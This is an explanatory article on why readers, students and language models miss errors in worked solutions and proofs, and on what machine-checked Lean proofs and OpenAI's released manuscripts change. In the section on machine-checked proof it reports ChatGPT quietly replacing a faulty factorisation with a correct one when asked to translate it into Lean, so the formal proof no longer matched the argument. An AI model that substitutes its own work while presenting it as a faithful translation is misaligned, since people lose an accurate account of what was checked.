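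In all three of LaCour and colleagues' studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious, although they used the calculator as much as other students. Putting the calculation in a story also helped when the errors were larger. In one version, the subtraction gave a grandmother's age, so students could also judge the answer, 114, by whether it was a likely age.

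In the third study, the researchers offered students a chance to win a $5 gift card for doing well. They scored higher on the numeracy questions than students in the earlier studies, but they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second study.

It is less certain that the students were deferring to the calculator, since they may have copied the number without thinking about where it came from. To distinguish deference from inattention, the researchers would have needed to show other students the same wrong answers from a source they trusted less, such as a classmate.

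### When deference is reasonable

For a novice, trusting a good source is often the best policy. Suppose Ben checks 1,000 textbook solutions, 1% of which are flawed, and rejects 60% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the correct ones. He will reject six of the ten flawed solutions but also 99 of the 990 correct ones, so fewer than 6% of his rejections will be justified. He will judge 897 solutions correctly, but he would have been right about 990 if he had trusted the book.

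So when Ben disagrees with the textbook, he should usually suspect himself first. He has less reason to trust a source if it is less reliable on this kind of problem, if a mistake would have serious consequences, or if he has a check that rarely goes wrong, such as putting the answer back into the original problem. He also has less reason to trust it if nobody else has checked it carefully. A mathematician who accepts a proof because many colleagues have had years to check it is assuming that some of them did check it, rather than accepting it for the same reason.

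Trusting a source, however reliable, doesn't help a reader locate an error. Knowing that 99% of a textbook's solutions are correct gives a reader no more reason to doubt step 2 than step 5. A teacher can point to the faulty step, but then the reader hasn't found it independently.

A source may also give correct answers that don't reveal the error. In the second study, LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², and on this problem the calculator worked properly. By convention, the minus sign applies after the squaring, so the answer is −27.5625. But 18% of the students typed in −5.25 × −5.25, and the calculator correctly gave them 27.5625. All of them got the question wrong, and repeating the calculation on other reliable calculators would not have shown them why, because they had chosen the wrong calculation.

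## Confidence in wrong judgments of correctness

The harm done by a missed error depends partly on how confident the reader is. Readers who wrongly accept a solution but have doubts may look again or ask someone, which readers who feel sure have no reason to do.

*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) defines calibration as the relationship between people's confidence in their knowledge and the knowledge they can demonstrate. For someone checking solutions, it is the match between how sure they are of their judgments and how often those judgments are right.

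### Bias and resolution

Suppose a reader judges 20 solutions, says how sure she is of each verdict, and gets 11 right, or 55%. If her confidence averages 80%, her bias is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. Bias is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive figure means overconfidence. (This is not the signal detection bias, c, because a reader can lean heavily towards one verdict without feeling sure.)

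Resolution is how much higher confidence is when a verdict is right than when it is wrong. The table shows three hypothetical readers who each got 11 of 20 verdicts right.

| Reader | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Bias | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 80% | 80% | 25 points | 0 points |
| Dana | 89% | 69% | 25 points | 20 points |
| Eli | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 0 points |

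Carl and Dana are equally overconfident, but Dana can find many of her mistakes by rechecking the verdicts she is least sure of. Eli has no overall bias, but he can't use his confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck. A teacher who persuades Carl to be more modest may only make him like Eli, removing his bias without helping him find his mistakes.

Another measure of resolution is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone with no resolution. Tibbs, Tuvilleja and Reck (2026), in *Self-reported certainty in engineering students' knowledge of bioinstrumentation*, used this measure with 31 students who answered short quizzes in a laboratory course. Certainty was a reliable guide to correctness on 11 of 13 questions, and on six of them the chance was above 80%. But the students were too sure of themselves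 at the highest level of certainty, where only 86% of their answers were right. Each question had fewer than 20 responses, so the figures for single questions are rough. The students were also answering from their own knowledge rather than checking someone else's work.

### Why a missed error can feel like understanding

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students three short texts each. Two of the three ended with a pair of adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. The researchers told the students to search for contradictions and showed them some in a practice text. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4.

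One text reported that Americans' political opinions kept changing. In one version, the last sentence then explained "this stability", a phrase that refers back to something the reader should already know and so prompts a comparison with the previous sentence. In another version, the last sentence presented stable opinions as a new conclusion, so the reader had less reason to look back. Half of the students read only the final paragraph of each text, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first.

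| Text | Missed the contradiction (of 47) | Missed it and claimed to understand |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, last sentence refers back | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph, last sentence draws a new conclusion | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs, last sentence refers back | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs, last sentence draws a new conclusion | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

Students' ratings of their own understanding differed little whether they missed the contradiction or found it. They claimed good understanding in 45 of the 66 cases where they missed it (68%) and 97 of the 122 cases where they found it (80%). In the bottom row of the table, the figures were 83% and 89%. This may be partly because the rating was ambiguous, since a student who has found a contradiction can fairly say either that they understood the text or that it made no sense.

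Students who read three paragraphs reported contradictions in sound texts more often than those who read one (30% compared with 17%). The longer texts gave them more sentences to object to, but their rate was also higher when only the last two sentences were counted (19% compared with 15%). This suggests that they were not using a stricter threshold for reporting contradictions, which could otherwise have explained why they missed more in the longer texts.

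In Markman's earlier work with primary school children, *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, even 12-year-olds called many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies comprehensible. Some other explanations for this are less likely, because the children remembered the information well, could draw the necessary inferences and were not generally reluctant to question what they read.

Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume by default that they understand. They keep this assumption until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar term or a statement that clashes with what they remember. Applied to the $96 solution to the shirt problem, this gives the following sequence:

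1. The reader checks both calculations and finds them correct.
2. The words are also familiar, so nothing interrupts them.
3. They feel that they have understood the solution.
4. They take this feeling as evidence that the solution is correct.

The default assumption explains the first three steps. The fourth goes beyond what Glenberg and colleagues tested, because their students rated understanding, not correctness. It is plausible because, as the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) explains, people often infer that they comprehend something rather than sensing directly what they know. Someone who reads the $96 solution may be right to feel that they understand what its author did, and go wrong only in treating that as a reason to believe the answer. One of Selden and Selden's students did something like this when she accepted the converse argument because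 it was the easiest to understand.

Readers may also base their confidence on how they see their own expertise. In Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields and rated how well they could verify inferences from each. Their confidence matched their performance well across the two fields, but within a field the match was worse for students with more expertise in it. A physics student who rated every physics text high and every music text low would produce this pattern without assessing any individual text.

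*Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) says that people had cited this result for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their own understanding less accurately than novices. The result is weaker evidence for this than its use suggests, because an expert who understands nearly every text has few failures that low confidence could predict. The association between confidence and performance can therefore be weak even if the expert is usually right to feel confident.

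### What pupils think they have learned from a worked solution

Someone who has just read a correct solution may also misjudge whether they could now solve a similar problem. In *Effects of Problem Solving after Worked Example Study on Primary School Children's Monitoring Accuracy*, Baars, Van Gog and colleagues (2014) tested this with 135 Dutch fifth-graders, aged about 11. The pupils studied solutions to six water-jug problems. For example, to measure 12 litres with jugs of 20, 5 and 3 litres, one can fill the largest jug and then fill the other two from it (20 − 5 − 3 = 12).

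The pupils predicted, from 0 to 6, how well they would solve a similar problem on a later test that scored each problem out of six. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups only read the solutions, while the other three also solved each problem, with the solution out of sight, before predicting.

| Measure, in points out of six | Read only (two groups) | Read, then solved (three groups) |
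|---|---|---|
| Prediction minus test score | 0.69, 0.78 | 0.27, 0.21, −0.04 |
| Size of the difference, ignoring its direction | 1.98, 2.04 | 2.09, 1.90, 1.79 |

Pupils who only read the solutions overestimated their later scores. Those who also solved the problems did not overestimate on average, but their individual predictions were still wrong by about two points. The average hid these errors because predictions that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. Averaging over problems also hid errors, because pupils across all five groups underestimated their scores on the easier problems by 0.73 points and overestimated them on the harder ones by 1.47.

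Older pupils showed a different bias in Baars, Visser and colleagues' *Completion of partially worked-out examples as a generation strategy* (2013). The researchers gave 66 pupils aged 14 and 15 three heredity problems, each with a six-step solution. Half read complete solutions, and half filled in the fourth and fifth steps themselves. On average, the readers predicted that they would get 3.29 steps right on a similar problem, while those who completed steps predicted 2.00. Their test scores, about 3.1 and 2.8, did not differ significantly. Completing steps therefore led pupils to underestimate themselves, while the readers showed no significant bias.

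The pupils who filled in steps also reported more mental effort (6.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.6 in the other group). In both groups, pupils who reported more effort predicted lower scores, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.68. This would fit with pupils treating ease as a sign of learning. But weaker pupils may also have found the solutions harder and realistically expected to do worse, so the correlations alone don't show that any pupils misjudged how well they would do because of the effort they felt.

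Neither experiment improved pupils' choices about which solutions to study again. In a later experiment with 143 pupils aged 14 and 15, reported in Baars, van Gog and colleagues' *Effects of problem solving after worked example study* (2016), practice problems improved both the accuracy of pupils' predictions and their choices about restudying, but not their test scores.

In all three experiments, the pupils judged their own ability, not whether a solution was correct. The results show that trying a problem can change how confident someone feels after reading its solution. They don't show that trying it would make a reader suspicious of a flawed solution, although someone who gets $100 for the shirt problem has an obvious reason to question a solution that gives $96.

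*The influence of the order and congruency* (2022) describes an experiment in which 83 university students learned Vedic mathematics, a collection of shortcuts for arithmetic, from correct and erroneous examples. Those who studied an erroneous example before a correct one assessed their own learning more accurately than those who saw the correct one first, but the order had no direct effect on how much they learned. This evidence is only indirect, because the students judged their own learning rather than whether a solution was correct.

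### Whether weak performers recognise better work

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who lack a skill often lack the ability to recognize that they lack it. If so, the readers who are worst at finding errors would also be the least likely to suspect they had missed one.

In one study, Cornell undergraduates took a grammar test. Students in the bottom quarter scored around the 10th percentile on average but put their grammar ability at about the 67th. Some weeks later, 17 of these students and 19 from the top quarter each graded five tests that other students had taken. The grades they gave correlated with the real scores at an average of 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. After grading the tests, the strong students raised their estimates of themselves, but the weak students did not lower theirs.

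Krueger and Mueller (2002) objected that two ordinary facts could explain why the weak students overrated themselves. The first is that most people rate themselves above average. Suppose everyone puts themselves at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, will seem to overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will seem to underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's even though no group had more insight than another.

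The second is regression to the mean. A single test measures skill imperfectly, so the people with the lowest scores include some who did worse than they usually would. Their skill is higher than their score suggests, so an accurate opinion of it will look inflated compared with the score.

Kruger and Dunning replied that these facts could not explain all of their results, such as the difference in how well students graded other people's tests. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008), who included Kruger and Dunning, corrected for the tests' unreliability and reported that weak performers still overestimated themselves considerably. But Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with test scores and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) ran large replications with grammar and logic questions and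 found the best fit with a model in which weak performers are worse at telling whether they have answered correctly.

The grading results are more relevant to checking solutions than the disputed self-estimates. A general tendency to rate oneself highly cannot lower the correlation between the grades a person gives and the scores other people earned. The grading task suggests that students who made more grammar mistakes were also worse at judging other people's answers, though the groups were small and five tests give only a noisy correlation for each grader. But the students did not say how sure they were of each grade, so the weak checkers could have known that their grades were inaccurate.

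### Confidence in verdicts on proofs

Researchers have rarely collected confidence ratings for judgments of proofs. The claim that novices feel sure when they accept a flawed solution is therefore largely inferred from studies of reading comprehension and self-assessment.

*Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, 2009) reports ratings that come close to measuring confidence in wrong judgments. The Center's researchers used a test that Weber had designed to interview 24 number theory students, 14 from inquiry-based courses and 10 from other courses. The students rated each of ten arguments from 1 to 5.

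| Rating | Inquiry-based: valid arguments | Inquiry-based: invalid | Other courses: valid | Other courses: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well they understood it | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| How far it convinced them | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| How well it explained the result | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The students felt they understood invalid arguments about as well as valid ones, so their feeling of understanding was almost useless as a sign of validity. But they found the invalid arguments less convincing, so they were responding to something besides that feeling. The students were volunteers who were good at mathematics, and weaker students might have distinguished less between valid and invalid arguments.

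However, none of these ratings measures confidence in a verdict, so they can't show whether the students were overconfident. A student who is certain that an argument is invalid may find it completely unconvincing, and one who knows that a picture isn't a proof may still reasonably find it persuasive.

The Loughborough eye-movement study asked for confidence in each verdict, on a scale from 0 ("a total guess") to 4 ("completely certain"), but its analysis focused on how people read. Ratings like these could show resolution. To calculate bias, researchers would also need to know what percentage a reader means by a rating of 2 or 3, and which verdicts are right. Deciding which verdicts are right is a problem when mathematicians disagree about an argument.

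Selden and Selden suspected that students' ability to judge proofs was more limited than the students or their instructors realised. The undergraduates they interviewed could answer "unsure", so their first verdicts are a crude record of confidence. All ten rejections were right, but only five of the 13 acceptances were, so acceptances deserved much less confidence than rejections, at least in that interview.

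Three of the four arguments were flawed, though, which makes acceptances look especially bad. Ben, the hypothetical reader, rejects 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of correct ones. If one solution in ten is flawed, 95% of the solutions he accepts are correct. If three in four are flawed, only 43% are. If he is used to the first mix and feels 95% sure whenever he accepts a solution, he would appear overconfident by 52 points in his acceptances on a test with the second mix, even though his confidence is right for the solutions he usually reads. A fair test of overconfidence would have to use a realistic share of flawed solutions, or readers would have to know the share before they start.

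## Whether checking a solution is easier than producing it

People who follow a solution they could not have written often assume they can at least check it, and for some problems they can. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051, a solver can try dividing by each prime in order, and the first that works is 83, the 23rd prime. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

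The shirt problem also has an easy test: take 20% off the proposed price and see whether that leaves $80. This takes less knowledge than solving the problem, which requires working backward from the discounted price. The $96 solution went wrong at that step.

Many answers have no such test. In the earlier problem about drawing two red balls from a bag, the wrong solution gave the chance as 9/25 (36%) instead of 3/10 (30%). A reader has no equation to substitute 9/25 into, so they would have to solve the problem themselves or repeat the draw several hundred times to tell 36% from 30%.

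### Why certificates don't describe readers

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking is easier. A certificate is extra information that lets a fixed procedure confirm a "yes" answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90, and one division confirms it. The class of problems called NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but this question, known as P versus NP, is unsolved.

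This definition doesn't fit a person checking a written solution. The procedure it describes needs no understanding, because the question and the certificate together contain everything it uses. A written solution leaves out many of the reasons that justify its steps, so the reader has to supply them. The definition also concerns how the work of checking grows as questions get longer, so it can't predict how hard a particular ten-line solution will be for a particular reader to check.

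The guarantee that an answer can be checked quickly applies only to "yes" answers. A seating plan that satisfies every guest's requests proves that such a plan exists, but if someone claims that none exists, there may be no short way to confirm it.

### Checking an answer and checking a derivation

Even a good test of the answer leaves the derivation unchecked, because faulty steps can lead to a true conclusion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a school-level example, a deliberately faulty proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it can't be negative, on the grounds that neither factor can be.

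The claim is true, so it will hold for every value of x that the reader tries. But the factorisation is wrong, and a reader who tests that step rather than the claim can find the error with one substitution. When x = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square multiplied by a number that is never negative in this range.

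Other steps have no quick test, and the reader has to notice that a warrant is missing, infer it and judge whether it holds. This can take the same knowledge as solving the problem. Suppose a solution reads "The sale price was $80, so the original price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = $100." The missing warrant is that the sale price is 80% of the original price, and a reader who can supply it could have solved the problem.

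Compare this with a short way to factorise 8051:

8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Few people would think of writing 8051 as a difference of two squares, but anyone who remembers some school algebra can confirm each equality in 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This solution is easy to check because it includes the idea that is hard to find and leaves out very little. How much easier checking is than solving therefore depends partly on how the author writes the solution, and some AI developers have trained models to write solutions that are easier to check.

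### How false alarms add up

Someone checking a derivation has many chances to fault a correct step. Suppose a reader wrongly faults 2% of correct steps, and each mistake is independent of the others. The reader will then fault at least one step in a correct 20-step solution about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). To bring this down to 5%, the reader could fault only about one correct step in 390.

A reader who is quite good at judging single steps can therefore be poor at judging long solutions. The table is based on an assumed d′ of 2 for each step, so a reader who faults 2% of correct steps catches 48% of faulty ones. Each flawed solution contains one faulty step, and the reader calls a solution flawed if they object to any step.

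| Steps in the solution | False alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ for whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 52% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 64% | 81% | 0.5 |

The hit rate rises with the length of the solution only because the reader becomes more likely to object to a correct step. In a flawed 50-step solution, the reader still notices the real error only 48% of the time.

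Real doubts are unlikely to be independent. Someone who dislikes a piece of notation may object to it every time it appears, so their false alarms will be concentrated in fewer solutions, and the overall rate will be lower than in the table. Readers can also recheck a step they doubt, and the mathematicians in Weber's study often did so and then accepted the step. A novice who lacks the knowledge to settle a doubt has to either let it stand, which leads to false alarms, or ignore it, which leads to missed errors.

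Substituting an answer back into the problem avoids most of this, because a single short calculation gives the reader few chances to go wrong.

### When one member of a group is right

Some of the best evidence that people can recognise solutions they didn't find comes from groups. If one member solves a problem and the others fail, the group's answer depends partly on whether the others can recognise that the solution is correct. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, set four conditions for a solution to be demonstrable:

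1. The group agrees on a system of rules, such as arithmetic.
2. It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who haven't solved the problem know enough about the system to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

One proposal is that the more demonstrable a solution is, the fewer correct members a group needs before it adopts that solution. In the extreme case, known as "truth wins", one is enough. If five people each have a 30% chance of solving a problem independently, a group in which truth wins would be right 83% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one member solves it. If the group instead needed a majority of at least three correct members, it would be right only 16% of the time.

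The third condition is essentially that people can check solutions to problems they can't solve. Demonstrability requires this ability, but that isn't evidence that novices generally have it. Someone who has never learned how percentages work may not recognise a correct solution to the shirt problem, even after a patient explanation.

Groups perform best on problems with demonstrably correct solutions, according to Aramovich and Larson (2013) in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*. Researchers often attribute this to correct members showing the others how to solve the problem, but Aramovich and Larson point out that few studies have observed the discussions directly. The others might instead defer to whoever sounds most certain. A correct member can also answer questions, unlike a written solution.

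Groups may be better at rejecting wrong ideas than at recognising right ones. In Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead's *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), groups of four and sets of four people working separately tried to work out a rule from examples. The groups recognised correct rules about as well as the second-best individual, but matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. This may be because a single example can rule out a wrong rule, while several rules may fit all the examples seen so far.

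Mercier and Sperber (2019) repeat a classic point that a scoundrel's proof should convince "a competent audience" as well as an honest person's. They expected a source's status to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it after a given amount of effort. In an experiment they describe, people gave similar evaluations to equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The audience's competence matters because novices are often uncertain about an argument, and Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that a named expert makes a difference when readers are uncertain.

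### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

People may also check an argument more strictly when they think someone else wrote it. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested this by presenting people's own arguments as someone else's. The problems were syllogisms, which ask what follows from two premises. For example, if no penguins can fly and all penguins are birds, it follows that some birds cannot fly, but not that no birds can. In the experiment, participants had to supply one premise themselves.

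In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five syllogisms and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their own answer. On one of the five problems, the researchers had swapped the answers, so participants saw their own answer and argument attributed to someone else, and a different answer presented as their own.

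In the second experiment, 174 people gave quick answers, then justified or changed them, and only then saw the disguised argument. In both experiments, about half of the participants later said they had noticed a swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The table shows how the rest treated their own arguments.

| | Experiment 1 (108 people) | Experiment 2 (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
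| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected their own argument for a right answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. Earlier in the second experiment, when the same 86 people justified their own quick answers, they changed 20% of the wrong ones and 24% of the right ones, so they showed no ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

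Trouche and colleagues report that correct answers rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but the design produced part of this gain. Participants who had been wrong were shown the right answer as their own, so they could improve by keeping the answer on the screen. Choosing between the two answers at random would have given 50%. The difference between the two rows of the table is better evidence, because rejecting answers indiscriminately would have made the rows equal.

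Another weakness is that the main results exclude participants who said they had noticed a swap. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the disguised problem correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not, so the main results come disproportionately from weaker solvers. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover report on the research, mentions the sceptical interpretation that some participants paid little attention to the problems or their own answers.

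The experiments show that people can judge an argument more strictly, and somewhat more accurately, when they believe they disagree with it. They don't show that judging an argument takes less ability than solving the problem. The participants also had a competing answer in front of them, which was right whenever their own argument was wrong. A novice who turns to a worked solution because they are stuck has no competing answer, so they have less reason to disagree with the solution.

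### People who do both tasks

Two studies described earlier gave the same people both solving and checking tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Most of Selden and Selden's undergraduates could not prove the theorem but eventually judged most of the attempted proofs correctly. Chen and colleagues' novices, however, were much better at procedures than at correcting someone else's solution.

Neither study compares checking and solving fairly. A person who guesses whether a proof is valid will be right about half the time, but guessing won't produce a proof. The undergraduates also had the interviewer's help. Correcting a solution requires more than finding its error, and Chen and colleagues' procedural questions may have been easier. A better experiment would use one set of problems, randomly assign each person some to solve and others to check, and require them to name the first wrong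 step in any solution they rejected.

A language model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the error in a flawed solution to it. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school word problems. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, can solve about 97% of such problems, but it identified the first wrong step in only 50% of the flawed solutions, or 62% when it was also given a correct solution. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the error.

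Newer models may do much better, and people may not fail in the same way. But one difficulty that Srivatsa and colleagues identify would also affect a person. In one of their examples, the correct solution has three steps, while the student's has six and introduces an unknown, x, so the two can't be compared line by line. A reader who has solved a problem by one method may know that someone else's answer is wrong but still have to work through an unfamiliar method to find out why.

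### What machine-checked proof changes

A mathematician can avoid relying on a human reader to check each step by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs. The mathematician states the theorem and gives a proof in which every inference follows from stated rules, often with the software filling in routine parts. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each inference. A formal proof is a certificate in the computer scientist's sense because it leaves no warrants for a reader to supply. Fatigue and growing suspicion also don't affect the kernel's checks, so false alarms don't build up over hundreds of steps in the same way.

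noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what still needs attention. An author can add an extra axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it, or leave a gap marked with the word "sorry". A command reveals extra axioms. The harder problem is whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which a person has to judge.

The shirt problem shows why. Here are two statements that someone might write in Lean, in ordinary notation:

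- If x − 0.2 × 80 = 80, then x = 96.
- If x − 0.2 × x = 80, then x = 100.

Both are true, and Lean would accept a proof of either, but only the second describes a shirt that costs $80 after 20% off. To reject the first, a reader needs to know that the discount applies to the original price, which they also needed to know to find the error in the $96 solution. With machine checking, the reader has only one line to judge, but judging that line is no easier than before.

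A formal proof can also differ from the prose that accompanies it. Bastounis and colleagues gave their faulty factorisation to ChatGPT and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, which verified the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, an AI system asked to translate an argument can repair or replace it instead.

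Bastounis and colleagues found related mismatches in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and published a paper and a Lean version. An estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves less. The pressure estimates also differ in their bounds and the arguments behind them. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

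Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do that task in every case. Their result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out comparing a particular lemma with its formal version. They did this themselves, though they call the work delicate and very time-consuming.

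Formalising a proof used to be extremely slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, guesses that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, or 800 hours a page. This estimate depends heavily on his assumption that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, says its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. These are elapsed hours, with many agents working, so they can't be compared directly with Cook's person-hours. But they suggest that an AI system can now formalise and verify a long proof in less time than it took to find it.

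### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. On average, each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If specialists spent only ten hours on each family, checking them all would take 3,720 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

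Lean reduces the work of checking only for results that have a formal proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. For the rest, readers had to check the prose. Formalisation also doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, and it revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A reader can often find a sign error by redoing a calculation, but only after following the argument far enough to know which calculation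 to redo.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in the collection that were related to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the manuscripts had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. These expert expectations can't be used to calculate an error rate for the collection.

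Other experts struggled even to read the manuscripts. In her essay *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He called it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. If that result has a Lean proof, he can believe it once he has checked the formal statement. Without one, he would have to reconstruct the argument himself, which could take nearly as much mathematics as proving the result.

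## Instructions and training that help novices find errors

Checking a solution may take nearly as much knowledge as writing it, and telling novices who lack that knowledge to be more careful won't help. They have to learn it or find a check that doesn't depend on it. Other readers know enough to find an error but miss it because they never decide to check or because they look only at the calculations. A warning or a better way of reading might help them.

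### Asking people to check

The simplest intervention is to ask readers to judge whether a solution is correct. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, tested whether this changes how people read. Experts and novices each read two proofs, one to understand it and the other to judge whether it was valid. Their eye movements showed negligible differences between the two tasks in where they directed their attention, how demanding they seemed to find the reading, and how they moved through the text.

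This is surprising, because someone who reads for comprehension is supposed to start by assuming that the proof is valid. If readers had looked for warrants when asked to validate the proof, they should have moved their eyes between lines more often. Perhaps people asked to understand a proof in a laboratory already read it as carefully as they can. Novices may also have no separate way of reading for errors.

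Warnings may still help despite this result. Eye movements show where people look but not how convincing a step must be before they accept it, so a warning could change readers' verdicts without changing their eye movements. Both instructions also made the proof the reader's main task, so the result may not apply to someone who skims a solution to copy a method. Readers who are asked to assess validity also aren't told that an error is likely or what kind to look for.

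Warnings may help more when they are more specific. In the spreadsheet experiments, the students who knew to look for misspellings caught far more of the clerical errors, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

A warning can also make readers more suspicious without making them better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones. Suppose Ben rejects 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of correct ones. If a warning lowers his threshold for rejecting a solution by half a standard deviation, he will reject 77% of flawed solutions and 22% of correct ones. If ten solutions in 100 are flawed, he will catch about two more errors and wrongly reject about 11 more correct solutions.

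### Teaching readers to explain each line

Self-explanation means explaining to oneself why each step holds and how it connects to earlier ones. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis trained mathematics undergraduates to do this because they suspected that students often miss errors through superficial reading rather than an inability to reason. They cite a 2009 study by Weber in which students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument. Some of those students didn't think it was their job to resolve their confusion, and some accepted an argument even after finding a logical flaw in it.

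In the training, students learn to identify the main ideas in each line and to explain the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge. Before moving on, they ask themselves whether they understand the ideas in the line, why the author used them, how those ideas connect with others, and whether their explanation answers the questions they had.

Students also learn what doesn't count as an explanation. One practice text proves that 3.14 is rational by writing it as p/q, with p = 314 and q = 100. A student who says that p and q are whole numbers is only paraphrasing the line, and one who says "OK, I understand" is only monitoring their own understanding. A student would explain the line by saying that the author chose 314 and 100 because they are whole numbers and 314/100 = 3.14, and that 628 and 200 would also have worked.

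The table applies the four questions to the first step of the $96 shirt solution, "20% of 80 is 16".

| Question | Reader who knows how discounts work | Reader who thinks adding 20% undoes a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Do I understand the ideas in this line? | Yes, it finds a fifth of 80 | Yes, it finds a fifth of 80 |
| Why did the author use them? | To find how much the shop took off | To find how much the shop took off |
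| How do they connect with the problem and with what I know? | The shop took 20% off the original price, but 80 is the sale price | The discount was 20% and the price is 80 |
| Does my explanation answer my questions? | No, the line needs 20% of a price I don't know yet | Yes |

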